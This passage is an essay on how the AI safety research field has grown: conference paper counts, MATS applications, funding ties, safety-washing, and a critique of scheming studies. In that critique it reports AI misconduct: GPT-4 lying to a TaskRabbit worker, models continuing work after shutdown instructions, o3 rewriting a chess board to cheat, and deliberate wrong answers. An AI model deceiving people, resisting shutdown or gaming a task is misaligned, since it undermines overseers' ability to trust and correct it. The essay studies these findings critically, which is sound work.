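Ariel Conn had noticed some of these connections three years earlier, when she watched a series of White House meetings on AI. Researchers repeatedly insisted that people should discuss only short-term issues, then described work on control, transparency and bias, which also matter for advanced AI. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, told her that many researchers cared about the social effects of their work but found superintelligence remote, speculative and perhaps a little odd.

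The Google photo program that labelled Black people as gorillas is an example of a shared problem. People who study present harms discuss the error because it was insulting and unfair. Amodei also used it to illustrate what his paper calls distributional shift, in which a system is given something unlike the examples it learned from. The program had learned largely from pictures of white people, and it should have registered low confidence when given an unfamiliar face. A method for detecting this kind of uncertainty could help with photographs now and perhaps with far more capable systems later.

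Some long-term problems have no such present-day counterpart. More varied photographs would have helped Google's program, but they would not stop a machine from hiding its intentions. And researchers who can choose among shared problems will probably choose those that bring results soonest, so people who care only about the distant danger may have given up more than they gained.

### How much the field has grown

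A 2026 count posted on the Effective Altruism Forum found 2,328 AI safety papers among the 55,794 accepted since 2019 by three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified the papers by their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
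| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Most of the newcomers have no visible connection with the organisations that started the field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety group or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with full text available had one (about 16%). This is fairly good evidence that ordinary machine learning researchers have joined the field, although the search missed some links and many of the language model's decisions about what counts as safety were doubtful.

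A much broader count gives a less dramatic result. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, estimates that about 45,000 articles related to AI safety were published between 2018 and 2023, and that annual output grew by 312%. Safety was still only about 2% of AI research, because the rest of AI had also grown. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article, so other researchers were not shunning the field. But many of these articles had little to do with catastrophe. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, lists algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning among the main topics, so a study of whether lending software treats women fairly could count as AI safety.

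The twentyfold rise in applications to MATS also needs to be read with some care. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort and 2,210 for the tenth, in the summer of 2026. MATS runs two cohorts a year, so applications slightly less than doubled in two years, and they fell twice during that time.

Transformer's figure could still be right, because it covers an earlier period. According to its organisers, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in the summer of 2025. So applications must have grown almost eight times as much as places. If places grew about 2.6 times, applications grew twentyfold. The 4.3% rate includes applicants who completed only the first stage, and about 7% of those who finished every stage were accepted.

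Few of these applicants get in. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 126 of 2,203 applicants received offers in the summer of 2026. Most applicants are at the start of their careers, but the share with or working towards a doctorate rose from 20% in the sixth cohort to 28% in the ninth. MATS's summary mentions a slow trend towards less formal education, which these figures don't support, though those for the tenth cohort are incomplete. None of this shows whether established professors, whose absence the concern about image is meant to explain, have changed their minds.

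### What ChatGPT confuses

About 95% of the conference papers in the 2026 count appeared in 2023 or later. If making the work look like ordinary science had been enough to attract researchers, there would probably have been many more than nine papers out of 2,701 by 2019, three years after Amodei and colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The count may slightly understate the effect of this approach, because it puts reliability and explainability in a separate category, which would include some of the work that paper encouraged.

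ChatGPT gave researchers several new reasons to study safety, and most of them didn't depend on how anyone described the subject. Researchers now had a capable system to experiment on, and companies hired people to keep their chatbots from insulting customers or explaining how to make a weapon. Training a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests counts as alignment work, even if the person doing it has never read Bostrom or other writing on AI risk.

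The share of safety papers was already rising before ChatGPT, from 0.33% in 2019 to 0.96% in 2022, or about 42% a year. At that rate, it would have reached 3.9% in 2026, nearly half the actual figure. This projection is weak evidence that the remedy was already working and ChatGPT only doubled its effect, because it depends heavily on the 2019 count of nine papers. If there had been 18 papers that year, the same calculation would give only 1.6%.

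There is also no comparison group. Separating the two effects would require a second AI field whose researchers kept talking about extinction and got the same new machines and money. Researchers could at least survey people who joined after 2022 about what first interested them and whether they would have joined if the work had been about extinction.

The earlier work may have mattered even if it attracted few people at the time. When language models began to exploit badly chosen goals, researchers already had the term "reward hacking" and a list of causes and possible remedies that they could start testing at once.

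### Success without the original worry

Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, 657 are about interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside an AI system. Another 457 are about alignment training. Only 34 are about scheming and deception, and nine are about control, which means keeping an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. These last two topics, among the closest to the original fear of machines that escape human control, together make up less than 2% of the papers. Interpretability may be important for catching a deceptive machine, but a researcher can spend years studying it for other reasons.

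People in the field disagree about whether this matters. In a LessWrong discussion in 2025, an organiser of MATS rejected the claim that half its fellows couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk. But the organiser thought fellows spent much more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than they had three years before, and was glad of the change. MATS had often tried to run strategy workshops, but few people had taken much interest. A critic said they felt very pessimistic about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about the danger. Another participant cared more about whether recruits wanted to understand how intelligence works than whether they feared extinction, and thought many MATS projects looked shallow.

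I think the critic has a point, though it is easy to overstate. A chemist can discover a useful drug without worrying about cancer. But if nobody in a laboratory cares about cancer, they will probably choose problems that are easier to publish.

Money can also pull researchers towards a fashionable topic. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, quoted by Transformer, called the surge of interest in one branch of interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the enthusiasm of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe listed students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients among the reasons language researchers had taken up the topic.

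Companies also benefit from a respectable safety field. Transformer describes "safety-washing", in which a company's leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic, then present their own safety research as a reason to let them build it quickly, before somebody worse does. Outsiders struggle to identify this because the same research can be both sincere and good advertising. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get permission to publish. If so, the safety papers that companies publish are a favourable selection of what their researchers know.

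### Scheming and signing chimpanzees

Research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, follows Amodei's advice to run tests on real systems, but other scientists have still criticized it strongly. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Many people took this as evidence that she could combine words to describe something new. But her teachers had raised her like a child, and nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped his own chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to talk, later recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting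 Nim without noticing, and Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging repeatedly for an orange. When Terrace published this, funding for the field collapsed.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind so that the worker would do it. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, or that the full transcript isn't public. In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did so. The researchers took this as a warning that AI could hide its abilities, but a system that simply follows instructions would be expected to do the same.

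In some experiments, researchers tell a model to finish a task no matter what and later tell it to shut itself down. If the model sometimes keeps working, this looks like resistance to being switched off. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a comparison in which a model has to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. If it wavered just as often between desserts, the shutdown result would have more to do with contradictory instructions than with survival. This experiment is easy to run and is the kind of control the ape researchers neglected.

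Some of the evidence is stronger. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 model tried to cheat at chess, because it attempted to rewrite the board in 74% of games. They also praise the field for sharing its data and code. They work at Britain's AI Security Institute and want better experiments because they take the possibility of catastrophe seriously.

They also make the familiar complaint that researchers who worry about rogue machines may be too ready to see one. They say most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping group of people who belong to a close community and expect very powerful AI soon, and that none of the main studies they reviewed had yet passed formal peer review, as far as they could tell. Since then, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 has made it harder to dismiss all such behaviour as a product of contrived stories, but it doesn't show that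 the earlier experiments were sound, or that words such as "pretend" and "want" are right for what AI systems do.

### A small world

When a subject looks like ordinary science, scholars expect its researchers to behave like ordinary scientists. But safety researchers often post their results on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum. New members of the Forum must first earn the trust of existing ones, and a job in alignment isn't enough. LessWrong also carries posts on subjects such as techno-eugenics. Krueger warned LessWrong users that some of the confident claims on the site made established academics think its members didn't know enough to recognise their own ignorance.

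Researchers outside universities gave Krueger three reasons for skipping academic venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. None of these reasons involves ridicule by academics. Academics who work on language complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore their conferences and then rediscover existing methods.

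The same few donors, companies and friendships also connect much of the field. Transformer gives the example of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it hired people from organisations close to effective altruism. It began as a project of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five others and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Academics also have spouses in their field and review their friends' papers, and these ties don't show that METR's tests are wrong. But that will not reassure academics who already feel the suspicion that Saphra likened to meeting a religious recruiter.

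Safety researchers reply that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Referees are unpaid and overworked, and so many now use ChatGPT to read papers for them that one leading conference has condemned the practice. Machine learning researchers of every kind post papers online before review, so safety researchers are less unusual in this than critics suggest. But these are better reasons for posting a paper early than for never submitting it to a conference afterwards.

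One reader told Transformer that most of its criticism felt a few years out of date. Another said that most MATS fellows do publish at a main conference, and that the rest do work that doesn't interest academics. This is hard to confirm, because MATS says its more than 450 researchers have co-authored over 150 papers but doesn't say how many reached a conference. In the 2026 count, MATS was the main organisation behind 48 papers at the three conferences, more than any other institution, so its fellows are hardly cut off from academic science. Several fellows may share a paper, and the count omits other conferences and many papers that universities led, so the second reader may be right about MATS.

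### Effective altruism's scandals

Association with effective altruism became more awkward in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's most famous donor, and his foundation had paid for work on AI safety. A jury later convicted him of fraud. Scholars might naturally have become warier of a field that had taken his money.

Good evidence that the scandal put researchers off is hard to find. ChatGPT appeared in the same month, so any damage is hard to separate from the effects of the largest rise in interest the field has ever had. Safety papers at the three conferences more than doubled in 2023 and more than tripled the year after. The scandal clearly didn't stop researchers from working on the subject, but the field might have grown faster without it. The academics Transformer quotes complain about recruitment, poor scholarship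 and neglected conferences, and don't mention fraud. A survey could ask researchers whether they would accept a grant from a donor tied to effective altruism, and whether they would accept the same grant from a government.

A scholar who dislikes the movement can now largely avoid it. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest private funder, appears in the acknowledgments of only 120 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers. Avoiding the movement would be harder if she wanted to study scheming, because she would have to rely mostly on the work of the small community that Summerfield and colleagues describe.
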